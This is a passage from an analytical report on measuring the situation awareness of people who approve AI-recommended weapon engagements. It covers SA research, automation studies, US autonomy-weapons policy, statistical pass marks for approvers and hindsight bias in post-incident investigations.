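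Moens and colleagues also say SAGAT predicts performance better than SPAM, whereas Endsley had judged the two equally predictive. The reanalysis by Bakdash and colleagues gives little reason to prefer SAGAT on this point. Endsley's filtered averages were 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, but including all the results lowered SAGAT's average more than SPAM's.

A navy's own test might also do worse than these averages. Moens and colleagues suspect that the queries in published studies are better than those people use in practice.

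The other review, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), is a meta-analysis in *Ergonomics*. Yuan, Zhao and Jia pooled 265 effects from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024, and they describe the association between SA and performance as moderately positive. Their result may be close to the correlation of 0.26 that Bakdash and colleagues called "weak", because researchers often call a correlation of about 0.3 moderate.

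Yuan and colleagues examined seven possible influences on SA, and the type of task had the strongest association with it. A score from one task may therefore not apply to another. For example, an officer who scores well while planning a land operation may not score well with 90 seconds to judge an aircraft.

### A group and one person

The evidence supports fairly confident claims about groups, for example that approvers in a simulation are more likely to know a particular fact with one display than with another. Claiming that they will also make better decisions goes further. Suppose a navy has 100 approvers and keeps the 50 with the highest SA scores. With a correlation of 0.26, about 29 of those 50 would be in the better half at making decisions, compared with 25 if the navy had chosen at random. That improvement is worth having if the test is cheap, but 21 of the 50 rejected approvers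 would also have been in the better half.

A total score is much weaker evidence about one person. If the test in the map experiment was as consistent as the medical one that scored 0.64, a student who got 11 of the 24 queries right could plausibly have an underlying level anywhere from 7 to 15, given how widely the students' scores varied. That range would cover most of the class. It would therefore be unjustified to call the student less aware than a classmate who got 14, or to tell a court that an approver with a similar score did not understand a particular attack.

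A single answer can be better evidence than the total score. If an approver in a simulator says very confidently that track 2207 is descending when it is climbing, the approver almost certainly has a false belief about its altitude at that moment. This holds despite the weak average correlation between SA and performance, because the answer is evidence of what the approver believes about a fact that matters to the decision, not a prediction of performance. A score of 18 out of 24 could include the same mistake, but an investigator couldn't identify it from the score alone.

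## What have these measures found in command-and-control tasks?

Very few studies have used awareness queries with people deciding whether to fire a weapon. The closest evidence comes from simulated radar tasks, air-defence teams, infantry officers and rescue staff, and most of it is group averages. It still shows which facts people tend to lose track of, and what can go wrong when one person relies on others' knowledge to make a decision.

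### When a machine makes the choice

Mica Endsley and David Kaber divide the work of controlling a system into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. In the example of track 2207, software monitors the radar picture and selects "engage". The approver consents, and the ship's weapon system carries out the launch.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had 30 people deal with targets moving across a radar-like display. The researchers varied which functions the person performed and which the computer did. They also made the automation fail several times to see how well people took over.

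Participants had higher SA and a lower workload when the computer selected the option, perhaps because they had more time to watch. Their results improved only slightly, so the extra awareness made little practical difference. Performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions and was working, but people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well when it failed.

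Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, extended this work to automation that switches control between person and computer. Operators again had better situation awareness when the computer helped with decisions than when it took over monitoring or carried out actions.

These findings suggest that the software that flagged track 2207 could help or hurt an approver's situation awareness, because it both monitors and selects. The approver may have attention to spare because the software does the selecting, but may never have looked at the track before the alert appeared because the software also does the monitoring.

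Automation can also affect one level of SA and leave another largely unchanged. In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Esin Kiris, an expert system advised people on navigation decisions for a car journey. Full automation lowered participants' comprehension but had little effect on how well they perceived the data. The researchers thought this happened because people who passively watch a system do less with the information than people who have to use it.

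An approver in that position could correctly report that track 2207 is climbing, is sending a civil code and is inside the corridor, without having connected those facts. A total score could hide this, as it hid the weak projection in the invented session described earlier.

### Air-defence teams

In a North American air-defence simulator, Debra Jones and Endsley studied teams whose work was much closer to an approver's. Their job, known as air sovereignty, is to watch a country's airspace and deal with aircraft that should not be there. But the researchers were mainly testing a measure, the real-time probe, so the experiment is better evidence about probes than about crews.

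In *Use of Real-Time Probes for Measuring Situation Awareness*, Jones and Endsley (2004) found a weak but significant correlation between probes and SAGAT queries, for both the accuracy and the speed of the answers. The probes also correlated with workload, so a navy that used them to compare watches would partly be comparing how much traffic each watch had.

### Captains, lieutenants and the enemy's next move

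The American study of platoon leaders gives more detail about what people knew. Strater and colleagues tested seven captains who had led a platoon and seven lieutenants who had not. Each officer commanded a simulated platoon in an assault and then in the defence of a small town, with role-players as the squad leaders and the company commander. The simulation stopped three times in each mission, and the officer had up to four minutes to answer 13 queries.

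The researchers published their averages on a transformed scale. The table converts four of them back into approximate percentages of correct answers.

| Level | Query | Captains | Lieutenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many casualties have you suffered? | 79% | 77% |
| 2 | Which enemy element is the greatest threat? | 79% | 46% |
| 2 | Where is the enemy strongest? | 71% | 41% |
| 3 | What will the enemy do in the next five minutes? | 44% | 41% |

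The captains were much better than the lieutenants at judging the threat, which is the part of the job most like an approver's, but no better at predicting what the enemy would do. The two groups' overall SAGAT scores did not differ significantly, partly because the lieutenants knew more about where their own side was strongest.

The projection scores fell sharply as the assault went on. All 13 officers with usable data correctly predicted the enemy's next action at the first stop, but only 11 did at the second and two at the third. Strater and colleagues suggest that this happened because the officers' pre-mission briefing was going out of date. The students in the campus map experiment also did worst at projection. An approver who starts a watch with an intelligence report that an attack is likely could have the same problem hours later, when the report no longer describes the situation.

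The casualty query shows how a scenario can inflate a score. During the defence, every officer answered it correctly at every stop, because the platoon had no casualties and the answer was always zero. During the assault, when there were casualties, only 54% of answers were right. An approver tested mostly on a quiet radar picture could get a high score for the same reason.

Three features of the study make these results less certain. The assault always came before the defence, so differences between the missions may partly reflect practice or tiredness. The simulation did not depict the enemy units, and the scorers had to allow some latitude about the units' locations. The statistical analysis treated 81 sets of answers as independent, although they came from only 14 people. Bakdash and colleagues criticised the same practice in other SA research.

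*Exploring Cognitive Aspects of Command and Control* (Ockerman, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which Navy personnel stayed awake for 36 hours and performed a sonar task. Fatigue affected their SA, but the effect varied greatly between people. An average for tired crews would therefore be a poor guide to how much a particular approver understood at the end of a long watch.

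### Armed drones and AI advice

Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, warn that AI in command systems could leave people only supervising its outputs, without understanding enough to intervene. Recent experiments resemble this situation, but they mostly don't measure what operators know.

In *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026), 25 students with military ties each protected a convoy travelling through hostile territory. Participants supervised three simulated drone operators searching for missile sites and coordinated air strikes on the sites the operators found. An eye tracker followed each participant's gaze. If a participant missed an important change, such as the loss of a drone, for three seconds, the display showed a message, changed colour or flashed a red box.

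Participants performed significantly better with these cues, although 88% did not notice them. The display had apparently guided most participants anyway. That may be fine for protecting a convoy, but it complicates any claim about what the person understood. If a box flashes around track 2207's altitude and the approver then refuses the attack, the better decision does not show whether the approver knew why the altitude mattered. A query just after the cue could show this.

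Looking at the critical areas of the screen was also an unreliable sign of awareness, since participants who looked at them longer and more often tended to perform worse. Similarly, in Pan and colleagues' model, controllers who kept returning to key areas had lower predicted SA.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, studied people monitoring autonomous vehicles on the ground and in the air. Tactile alerts, with or without a visual alert, raised SA scores compared with visual alerts alone and did not increase workload. But the scores came from SART, in which participants rate their own awareness, so they may have felt better informed without knowing more.

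Friedrich and Schulte address the approver's problem more directly. In their 2025 paper, they set out to examine situation awareness and moral judgement in missions that combine crewed aircraft with armed uncrewed ones.

### Two people with the same picture

All these results describe individuals, but most of what the captain of the Vincennes believed came from his crew. Researchers use "shared awareness" to mean the extent to which two team members have the same understanding of the things they both need to know. For example, the approver and the air-defence officer both need to know whether track 2207 is climbing, while the officer on the anti-submarine watch probably does not.

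Jones and Endsley list five possible outcomes when two people answer the same query. For track 2207, which is climbing, they might look like this:

| Approver's answer | Air-defence officer's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing | Climbing | Shared and accurate |
| Climbing | Descending | Not shared |
| Descending | Climbing | Not shared |
| Descending | Level | Different, and both wrong |
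| Descending | Descending | Shared but wrong |

If the approver believes that the track is descending only because the officer said so, their agreement still rests on one source. It can be mistaken for confirmation even when both are wrong, and a test that rewarded agreement would give this crew a good score.

Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, tried to measure how far two people share an accurate understanding of a situation. They studied 17 people on an American military course for staff who organise the rescue of missing or captured personnel. The trainees worked through five simulated scenarios, each with 3 to 12 incidents, such as a capsized fishing boat or an aircraft shot down over a hostile country. The Army, the Navy and special operations each had a separate room, and staff in a fourth, joint room had to keep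 track of everything. Trainees changed rooms between scenarios.

The exercise stopped three times in each scenario for seven queries. The first asked how many incidents the trainee knew of. The others asked for details of each incident, such as who was coordinating the rescue, how badly people were hurt and how serious the threat was. For each query, the researchers compared the two people's scores with this formula:

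similarity = 1 − |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of the query that each person answered correctly. If one person got 80% right and the other 40%, their similarity would be 1 − 0.4/1.2, or about 0.67. If either person got nothing right, the similarity was zero, so two people who were entirely wrong got no credit for agreeing.

Saner and colleagues also penalised people for missing incidents or reporting extra ones. A trainee who reported four incidents when there were three was out by a third, and so lost a third of their score. The researchers made a similar adjustment for pairs, based on both people's counting errors.

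| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| One person's awareness | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Awareness shared by two people | 0.60 | 0.40 |

No trainee answered every question correctly at any of the 15 stops. The individual scores are very low for rescue coordinators, but these people were still in training, and some incidents had only just reached one of the rooms when the exercise stopped.

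The score for pairs is almost twice the score for individuals, which is odd because two people cannot have more accurate knowledge in common than the less informed of them has. The formula allows this because it compares only how much each person got right, not which facts. Suppose a query covers two incidents, and each person is right about a different one. Both score 0.5, so their similarity is 1, although they share no correct answer. Two people who each got 10% right would also have a similarity of 1.

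Saner and colleagues acknowledge that their formula cannot separate agreement between two people from agreement with the truth. They could not record exactly what each person got wrong, because the coordinator who supplied the correct answers was also running the exercise. A navy that had the individual answers could more simply take the facts both people needed and calculate the proportion that both got right. In the example with two incidents, that proportion would be zero.

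The researchers expected people connected to the joint room to share more awareness, because that room was meant to collect and pass on information. Over the whole exercise, however, pairs further from the joint room had more similar scores, possibly because trainees in the other rooms passed information directly to each other. But the pattern ran the expected way in the first three scenarios and reversed strongly in the last. The 136 pairs also came from only 17 people, so the evidence is weaker than 136 independent pairs would provide. Still, an approver at the centre of a crew's reporting should not assume they have the same picture as the people who send the reports.

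### When the knowledge belongs to the crew

Neville Stanton and Paul Salmon developed a different account, called distributed awareness, in which knowledge belongs to the whole system of people and equipment. Each person knows what their job requires. People can know different things as long as their knowledge is compatible, and making everyone share everything would waste time and attention. On this view, researchers should study which information each person or piece of equipment holds and whether it reaches the people who need it in time.

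Endsley objects that equipment can hold information but cannot be aware of anything. The objection matters for responsibility because a radar display cannot be held responsible. But the distributed account describes a situation that individual scores miss, in which a crew can have all the information needed to identify an airliner although none of its members knows that it is an airliner.

Suppose track 2207 is a flight that took off 50 minutes late. An experimenter freezes the simulation and asks each crew member about their own job.

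| Crew member | Correct answers | What they know |
|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | 4 of 4 | An airliner left the nearby airport 50 minutes late |
| Timetable checker | 4 of 4 | No flight is due at this time |
| Identification operator | 4 of 4 | Track 2207 is sending a civil code |
| Approver | 5 of 6 | The track is rated a high threat, has ignored two warnings and matches no scheduled flight |

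The crew got 17 of 18 answers right (94%), but nobody knew that track 2207 was the late airliner. The radio operator did not know that anyone was trying to match a track to a flight, and the timetable checker had not heard about the delay. Each did their own job correctly. The one wrong answer came from the approver, who said the aircraft was probably hostile, a reasonable conclusion from what the others had reported.

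Saner and colleagues' formula would not reveal the gap. If a query asked for the two facts needed to identify the flight (the delay and the missing timetable entry), the radio operator and the timetable checker would each get half of it right, so their similarity score would be 1, the maximum.

In what psychologists call a hidden profile problem, a team has all the information needed to solve the problem, but no single member does. Ockerman and colleagues describe a study that used such problems to examine how three people shared information while planning a simulated strike from an aircraft carrier. For a later pilot study of how far the commander trusted the team's recommendations, the researchers distributed the facts so that the commander could reach the right decision only by trusting distant colleagues over those in the same room. Earlier experiments by others had found that people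 in partly scattered teams pay more attention to colleagues in the same place. On a warship, people may therefore give more weight to a mistaken report from someone at the next console than to a correct one from another compartment.

In 2015, an American air attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killed 42 people. Madison and colleagues attribute the mistake to inadequate intelligence and poor communication. General John Campbell, then the American commander in Afghanistan, said that the aircrew had sent the target's coordinates to their headquarters a minute before firing. The headquarters had access to a list of protected sites that included the hospital, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched.

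An approver who relies on reports therefore needs to know where each one came from. "No timetable match" could mean that someone has ruled out a civil flight, or only that someone has looked at a printed schedule. Three people who say that an aircraft is descending may each have read a separate display, or they may all have heard the same shout. Experimenters could test whether the approver knows the source of a report by asking who checked the fact and how. They could also ask every crew member the most important question, such as whether the track is an airliner, and compare the answers with a record of who told whom.

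The US Army uses briefings in which subordinates repeat the mission and explain their plans, so that a commander can correct misunderstandings before an operation begins. These briefings cannot keep a crew's understanding accurate once the situation changes. With 90 seconds to decide about track 2207, the approver might have time to ask one person to read out the altitude, but not to discover that the radio operator has heard about a late flight. Unless the radio operator speaks up, or the ship's procedures bring the two facts together, the approver could answer every query about the screen correctly and still not know what the aircraft is.

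## Could testing before deployment show that approvers will know enough?

A navy would want to discover a gap like the one about the late flight before the ship sails, while it can still change the displays, procedures or training. Its last good opportunity is usually the operational test, in which crews use new equipment under realistic conditions before it goes into general service. Green and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, wrote their 2023 article to improve how these tests measure SA.

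### How testers check awareness now

Green and colleagues describe SA measurement in American operational tests as "inconsistent and rarely objective", partly because testers disagree about what SA is. The other difficulty is keeping the combat realistic, because measuring SA often means pausing the action to question people, or at least having an accurate record of events soon after the mission to compare with what those people believed.

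Their advice depends on what the equipment is for. If it might affect SA but isn't meant to improve it, they suggest requiring that SA not get worse, and they accept well-tested self-ratings as evidence. If it is designed to improve SA, as most command-and-control systems are, they say the requirement should state which levels of awareness will improve and how, and testers should use objective measures to compare crews on the new system with crews on the old one.

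Software that recommends targets to an approver would normally fall into the more demanding group, and its testers would need queries written for that job. A general question, such as whether the operator feels sure they have seen everything critical, can be asked on any ship, but the approver who believed the shout about a dive would answer yes.

A comparison with older equipment can't show that approvers know enough. In the earlier example of two displays, 15 of the 40 approvers using the better one still got the answer wrong. The navy also needs a minimum standard, which the article does not set. The article is also only advice from three researchers.

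### What American policy requires

The main American policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It covers weapons that choose their own targets and "semi-autonomous" ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The display must be "readily understandable to trained operators", give clear feedback on the system's state, and show clearly how to turn functions on and off. Each armed service must test its weapons realistically, against enemies who adapt. It must also certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do, and keep reviewing that training so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy.

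These requirements mostly concern understanding the machine. An approver could explain exactly how the software ranks tracks and still believe that track 2207 is diving. The directive names no measure of SA and no pass mark for operators. It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but those thresholds apply to the autonomy's performance. The service has to certify that operators have been trained.

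The directive's senior review comes closest to a test of approvers. Before the armed forces field certain autonomous weapons, three senior officials must verify that the displays and training "have been demonstrated" to let people exercise appropriate judgement. But the weapon aimed at track 2207 would probably be exempt. If it can fire only at targets that a person has approved, it is semi-autonomous and doesn't need the review. Even with an automatic mode, it could be exempt if operators supervised that mode and used it only to defend a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles. So the weapon is exempt because a person makes the decision, but no senior official has to verify that the person can make it well. The ordinary rules on displays, training and testing still apply.

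If a navy bought the software that recommends targets separately from the missile, the software might even fall outside the directive, which applies only to weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that targeting software should count as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also calls for updated definitions.

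The directive may soon change. The department first issued it in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated it in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a rapid revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The memorandum calls for standard methods of testing AI and a curriculum on what AI can and cannot do, but it sets no standard for what an operator must know about a target.

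Rules on testing also depend on someone to check the results. At the Pentagon, an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, does this. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that the office had only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes on its oversight list, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The GAO also found that staff cuts and reorganisation had affected the office's oversight of 173 weapon programmes, Legis1 reports. In October, Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that the GAO had also found that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow its own AI guidelines.

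### Setting a pass mark

The invented approver answered 18 of 24 queries correctly, or 75%. The Wilson method, a standard way to estimate a range from a small sample, puts that approver's underlying success rate between about 55% and 88%. A navy that required 75% would pass this approver, who might know little more than half of what the test covers. The range is also too narrow, because the method treats the 24 answers as independent, but they came from only three freezes. An approver who has misread a track is likely to get several queries about it wrong.

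More queries would narrow the range, but a worse problem with an overall score is that correct answers to easy queries can make up for dangerous mistakes. Suppose the pass mark is 80%. An approver gets 22 of 24 right, or 92%, but wrongly believes that track 2207, an airliner, is descending and outside the civil corridor. This approver passes and may well destroy the airliner. Another gets 18 right, or 75%, and fails, although all six mistakes were about the exact speed or altitude of distant aircraft.

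The test therefore needs a list of critical queries, those where a single wrong answer could cause a wrongful attack. For track 2207 the list might include whether it is climbing, whether it is in a civil corridor and what else the missile could hit. An approver would have to reach the standard on each critical query, whatever their average on the rest.

Suppose the standard is to answer a critical query correctly at least 90% of the time. An approver who is right exactly 90% of the time has a 5.2% chance (0.9²⁸) of getting 28 in a row and a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of getting 29. So it takes 29 answers without a mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that the approver meets the standard.

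The table gives the requirements for some other standards. The times assume three freezes per 15-minute session, the most that Mica Endsley tested without finding an effect on performance.

| True success rate to show, with 95% confidence | Mistakes allowed | Answers needed | Simulator time for one approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 0 | 29 | 2½ hours |
| At least 90% | 1 | 46 | 4 hours |
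| At least 95% | 0 | 59 | 5 hours |
| At least 99% | 0 | 299 | 25 hours |

The test would fail many good approvers. Someone who is right 95% of the time exceeds the 90% standard but has only a 23% chance of getting 29 answers right in a row. Someone who is right 99% of the time would still fail about one attempt in four. Allowing retakes would weaken the test. With five attempts, an approver who is right exactly 90% of the time has a 21% chance of passing at least once.

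Guessing makes the standard less demanding than it looks. If a query has two possible answers, an approver who knows the answer 80% of the time and guesses otherwise will be right 90% of the time. To show that the approver knows the answer 90% of the time, the navy would need to require 95% correct, or 59 correct answers in a row.

Several critical queries create a similar problem. If an approver knows each of three facts 90% of the time, and the mistakes are unrelated, they know all three only 73% of the time. It would be safer to count a freeze as correct only if every critical answer is right. The 29 successes would then apply to the whole set of facts.

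### Why nobody knows what score is enough

Whether a 90% standard is high enough depends on what happens in the other 10% of cases. Suppose again that three in ten of the tracks that the software rates as high threats are airliners. An approver who misreads a critical fact 10% of the time would then misread an airliner in about three of every 100 recommendations. Under a 99% standard, that would fall to about three in every 1,000. Not every misreading would lead to an attack, but three in 100 would be unacceptable for a ship that receives hundreds of recommendations a year.

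No published study appears to establish what score is enough. Most SA experiments compare displays, methods or groups of people, so researchers only need to know which score is higher, not whether either is adequate. The modest average correlation between SA and performance doesn't identify a score above which people reliably make good decisions. Researchers could look for such a score by having many approvers judge realistic tracks and recording how often wrongful attacks follow each kind of mistake.

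That experiment could help a navy decide how many wrongful attacks to tolerate and how many real attackers to let through to avoid them, but the navy would still have to make and defend that choice. An approver who refuses every attack kills no airline passengers but may lose the ship. The standard would also have to reflect how much time the approver has and whether anyone else checks the decision.

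### From the simulator to a real watch

Twenty-nine correct answers show how an approver performs in conditions like those of the test, but a real watch can differ in important ways.

The first difference is that approvers know they are taking a test. If the simulator has only a few scenarios, they may also remember the solutions. An approver who has seen the late airliner twice will recognise it the third time without working anything out, so the 29 answers should come from 29 different situations. About half the tracks should be descending, or an approver could pass by always answering "climbing".

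Rare events are harder to reproduce. Suppose the software is better than in the last example and wrongly flags an airliner only once in 200 recommendations. An approver would have to review 5,800 recommendations to see 29 wrongly flagged airliners. At 90 seconds each, that would take 145 hours in the simulator, so testers would have to include airliners far more often, which teaches approvers to expect them. On a real watch, someone who has just seen 199 correct recommendations may hardly look at the next one. A few long sessions with a single mistake near the end would be a better test of this habit, although each would yield only one useful answer.

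Tiredness and faulty equipment, like the identification system on the Gettysburg, also affect what approvers know. Lack of sleep affected some people in the sonar experiment much more than others, so a navy can't test approvers when they are fresh and subtract a standard amount for fatigue. Suppose testers wanted 29 correct answers from an approver in every combination of fresh or tired, quiet or busy, and working or faulty equipment. The eight combinations would require 232 correct answers, which would take almost 20 hours in the simulator.

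A real attack may also move much faster. If six drones or aircraft arrive together, an approver with 90 seconds for all of them has 15 seconds for each, little more than half the time needed to look up the seven facts listed for track 2207. Passing a test with one track at a time would be poor evidence that the approver could understand six at once. Testers could raise the pace until approvers start to get critical queries wrong. The navy could then forbid approvals at any faster pace, and that limit might be more useful than the scores.

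Software updates can make even a good test result out of date. Suppose the old software treated a missing timetable entry as a strong sign of a threat, and approvers learned in training to discount it. The updated software ignores the timetable and gives more weight to radio silence. The screen still shows "High", but the rating is now based on different evidence. Approvers may keep correcting for a fault that no longer exists and miss a new one.

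The directive requires retesting after changes and separate tests for each new operating state of a weapon. But the stated aim of retesting is to make sure that "critical safety features have not been degraded", and the Department of Defense wants automated tools for this whenever feasible. These tools can run the new software through a million simulated tracks, but they don't test whether a person understands its advice. The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can reprogram the algorithms quickly, so updates could be frequent. If a navy with 40 approvers updated its software every month, repeating even the 29-answer test would take 100 hours of simulator time a month. The navy could instead retest a sample of approvers on the queries most likely to be affected, but most approvers would then have no up-to-date result.

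### Measuring control instead

A high score would also not show whether approvers can act on what they know. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried to measure meaningful human control directly (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen et al., 2025). They simulated an emergency unit in which participants played physicians during a pandemic. Patients arrived quickly, there were too few hospital beds, and the physicians had to decide who got one. Participants worked first alone and then with an AI system, and each tried all three ways of dividing the work.

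| Design | What happened in the experiment | A rough equivalent in air defence |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The AI gave information and advice | Software recommends attacks and a person approves or refuses each one |
| Shared work | The physician assigned some patients to the AI | A person leaves small drones to the software and judges aircraft personally |
| Advance instructions | The physician instructed the AI, which then triaged every patient on its own | A person sets rules before the watch and the software applies them |

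The researchers divided control into three parts. Subjective control is how much people feel in charge. The researchers propose assessing it by showing people important moments from the task afterwards and asking whether they had enough time, information and skill, and whether they were content with the decisions. Normative control is the ability to make the team follow outside rules, such as medical guidelines. Experts can assess it by checking the team's decisions against those rules. Moral control is the ability to make the team act on the person's own values. It matters most when the guidelines don't settle a decision, for example if they favour both younger and fitter patients and the choice is between a fit older patient and an unfit younger one.

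The measures detected differences between the designs. When the AI gave advice or shared the work, participants felt more engaged, could exercise more control and complied better with ethical guidelines. When the AI did all the triage under advance instructions, they reported a lower moral load and found the collaboration less believable. People may feel less burdened because they have stopped treating the decisions as their own, so a lower load is not necessarily an improvement.

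The result gives some support to keeping a person involved in each decision. But the researchers warn that a person who has to approve everything can become overloaded when time is short, and could lose control as a result. They call their task a simplification and don't draw final conclusions about real hospitals. The task is even less like work on a warship, where an enemy, unlike a patient, may try to deceive the person deciding.

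The measures also have weaknesses. Van den Bosch and colleagues call compliance with guidelines weak evidence of control, because a team can follow the rules by coincidence. Subjective control depends on people's own accounts, much as SA self-ratings do. The misinformed approver would probably report having had enough time and information, at least until the outcome revealed the error.

The suspicious approver is a better case for the TNO approach. SA queries would show that this approver read the data correctly, but not that they deferred to the software against their own judgement. Asking whether the decision matched their values might reveal this. A navy could use both methods in the same trials, with queries to find out what approvers know and the control measures to find out whether the job lets them use it.

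Van den Bosch and colleagues also discuss the complaint that definitions of control rely on vague terms such as "sufficient information", which people could argue about forever. They accept that nobody can settle such terms in general and conclude that researchers have to study particular teams doring particular tasks. A navy setting a pass mark likewise can't find out how much awareness is enough for approvers everywhere, but it can decide which facts matter on one kind of ship, with one version of the software and a stated amount of time.

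### What a test record can prove

It takes much less testing to reveal a badly designed job than to certify a good approver. Suppose 20 trained approvers, chosen at random, each face track 2207 once in the simulator, and 12 of them wrongly say that it is descending. The true error rate is then very likely between 39% and 78%. Even 39% is intolerable, so something must be wrong with the display, the procedures or the training. Showing this takes only 20 short trials, fewer than are needed to pass one approver on one query at the 90% standard.

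Good results can support a conclusion about the job too. If 29 approvers chosen at random each face a different flagged track and all get the critical facts right, the navy can be 95% confident that its approvers would be right at least 90% of the time in such conditions. That would be good evidence that the job allows people to understand what they are approving, but it would not certify any of the 29 individually.

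The test would also leave a written record of what the navy knew, which never exists for an approver. The record would show which version of the software the crews used, how long they had, which facts they got wrong and when the navy's leaders received the results. If 12 of 20 approvers misread the track in March and the navy sent the system to sea unchanged in June, nobody could plausibly say in November that the danger was unforeseeable. That would not settle how much blame the navy deserved.

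The record proves much less about the approver. Suppose the misinformed approver and the suspicious approver both got 29 out of 29 in the spring. Those scores show that both could read the display, and they make it less likely that either would misread a track. They can't show that one would believe a crew member's shout in November and never look at the altitude, or that the other would look, suspect an airliner and fire.

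## Can investigators establish afterwards what an approver knew?

After a real attack, investigators have to infer what the approver believed, because nobody stopped the engagement to ask. They have the ship's log and perhaps some wreckage. They can also ask what the approver remembers, study recordings of the event, or put similar people through a re-creation of it and test what they know.

### What the approver remembers

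Only the approver can report what was in their mind, but by the time investigators interview them, they usually know what the missile hit. This knowledge produces hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was more predictable than it was.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people a short account of a 19th-century war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who weren't told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at about 34% on average. Fischhoff told another group that the British had won and asked what they would have estimated without knowing that. Their average was about 57%. Groups told of a different ending found that ending more predictable.

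People also misremember estimates they actually made. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were. When the students later tried to recall their answers, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. An approver faces the same task when an interviewer asks, "How likely did you think it was that this was an airliner?"

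Hindsight bias is usually moderate. In a 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies, Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, the average person who knows an outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't know it. An approver's memory is therefore still evidence, but one who thought there was a 20% chance that the target was an airliner might sincerely recall having thought 40%. That could make a passing doubt look like proof of recklessness. An approver who fears prosecution also has a motive to remember being certain that the target was a fighter, and an investigator cannot tell how far this motive and hindsight bias cancel out.

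Interviewing the rest of the crew may not help, because witnesses who talk to each other can adopt details from each other. In 2003 Fiona Gabbert and colleagues showed pairs of people videos of the same crime filmed from different angles, so each person saw details that their partner could not. The participants believed they had watched the same video. Of those who discussed the event together, 71% later reported at least one detail they had only heard from their partner. Investigators should therefore interview crew members separately and early, although crew members who share a voice circuit will already have been talking since before the launch.

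Investigators can also learn more by asking about specific beliefs than by asking "Did you understand the situation?", which only invites a self-rating. If they ask "What did you think the altitude was doing, and how did you know?", they can compare the answer with the recordings. But the results of the campus map experiment suggest that even a structured interview may not recover what someone knew.

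A navy could avoid part of the problem by having approvers state their reason aloud as they consent. Saying "Engaging, military and descending" takes about two seconds, and the approver would say it before learning the result. The statement would still be partly a justification, so an approver who had doubts might not mention them.

Hindsight also affects the people who judge the approver. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in 1995 by asking some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter said yes. Other participants saw the same evidence but were told that a flood had happened, and more than half of them found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. A warning about hindsight made no significant difference.

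Knowing the outcome also affects experts' judgments. In a 1991 study by Robert Caplan and colleagues, 112 anaesthetists reviewed descriptions of medical care that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. An inquiry could reduce this effect by giving some reviewers the recordings of an engagement without telling them what the missile hit.

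### What the recordings show

Recordings, unlike memories, don't change when people learn the outcome, but each type of recording captures only part of what happened between the display and the decision.

| Recording | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | The altitude was on the display, and for how long | Whether the approver noticed it |
| Console log | The approver selected the track or opened its details | What they read there |
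| Voice | A crew member shouted that the track was diving, or the approver repeated it | Whether the approver believed it |
| Eye tracking | The approver's gaze rested on the altitude | Whether they took it in |

A screen recording is good evidence about the duty to verify a target because it shows what the approver could have checked. It can also mislead investigators, who know which figure mattered and can pause on it, whereas the approver saw that figure for a few seconds among dozens of others.

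People can look directly at something without noticing it. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths. They had put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average growth, into the last scan. Twenty radiologists did not notice it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. Presumably the four who noticed the gorilla had looked at it too, in which case only four of the 16 radiologists who looked at it knew it was there.

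They were not searching for the gorilla, so the experiment overstates how often an approver would look at an altitude readout and miss its meaning. But an approver who is sure that an aircraft is diving may look at the readout only to see how close the aircraft is to the ship's height, and fail to notice that the number is going up. More elaborate sensors would not establish what the approver knew, since even the best models predict awareness only roughly and don't identify particular beliefs.

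Voice recordings can be better evidence of what an approver believed than the other recordings are. If the approver says "he's diving, take him" just before pressing the button, the words are strong evidence of what the approver thought. If a crew member says it and the approver stays silent, the recording shows only that the approver could have heard it.

### Putting other people in the approver's place

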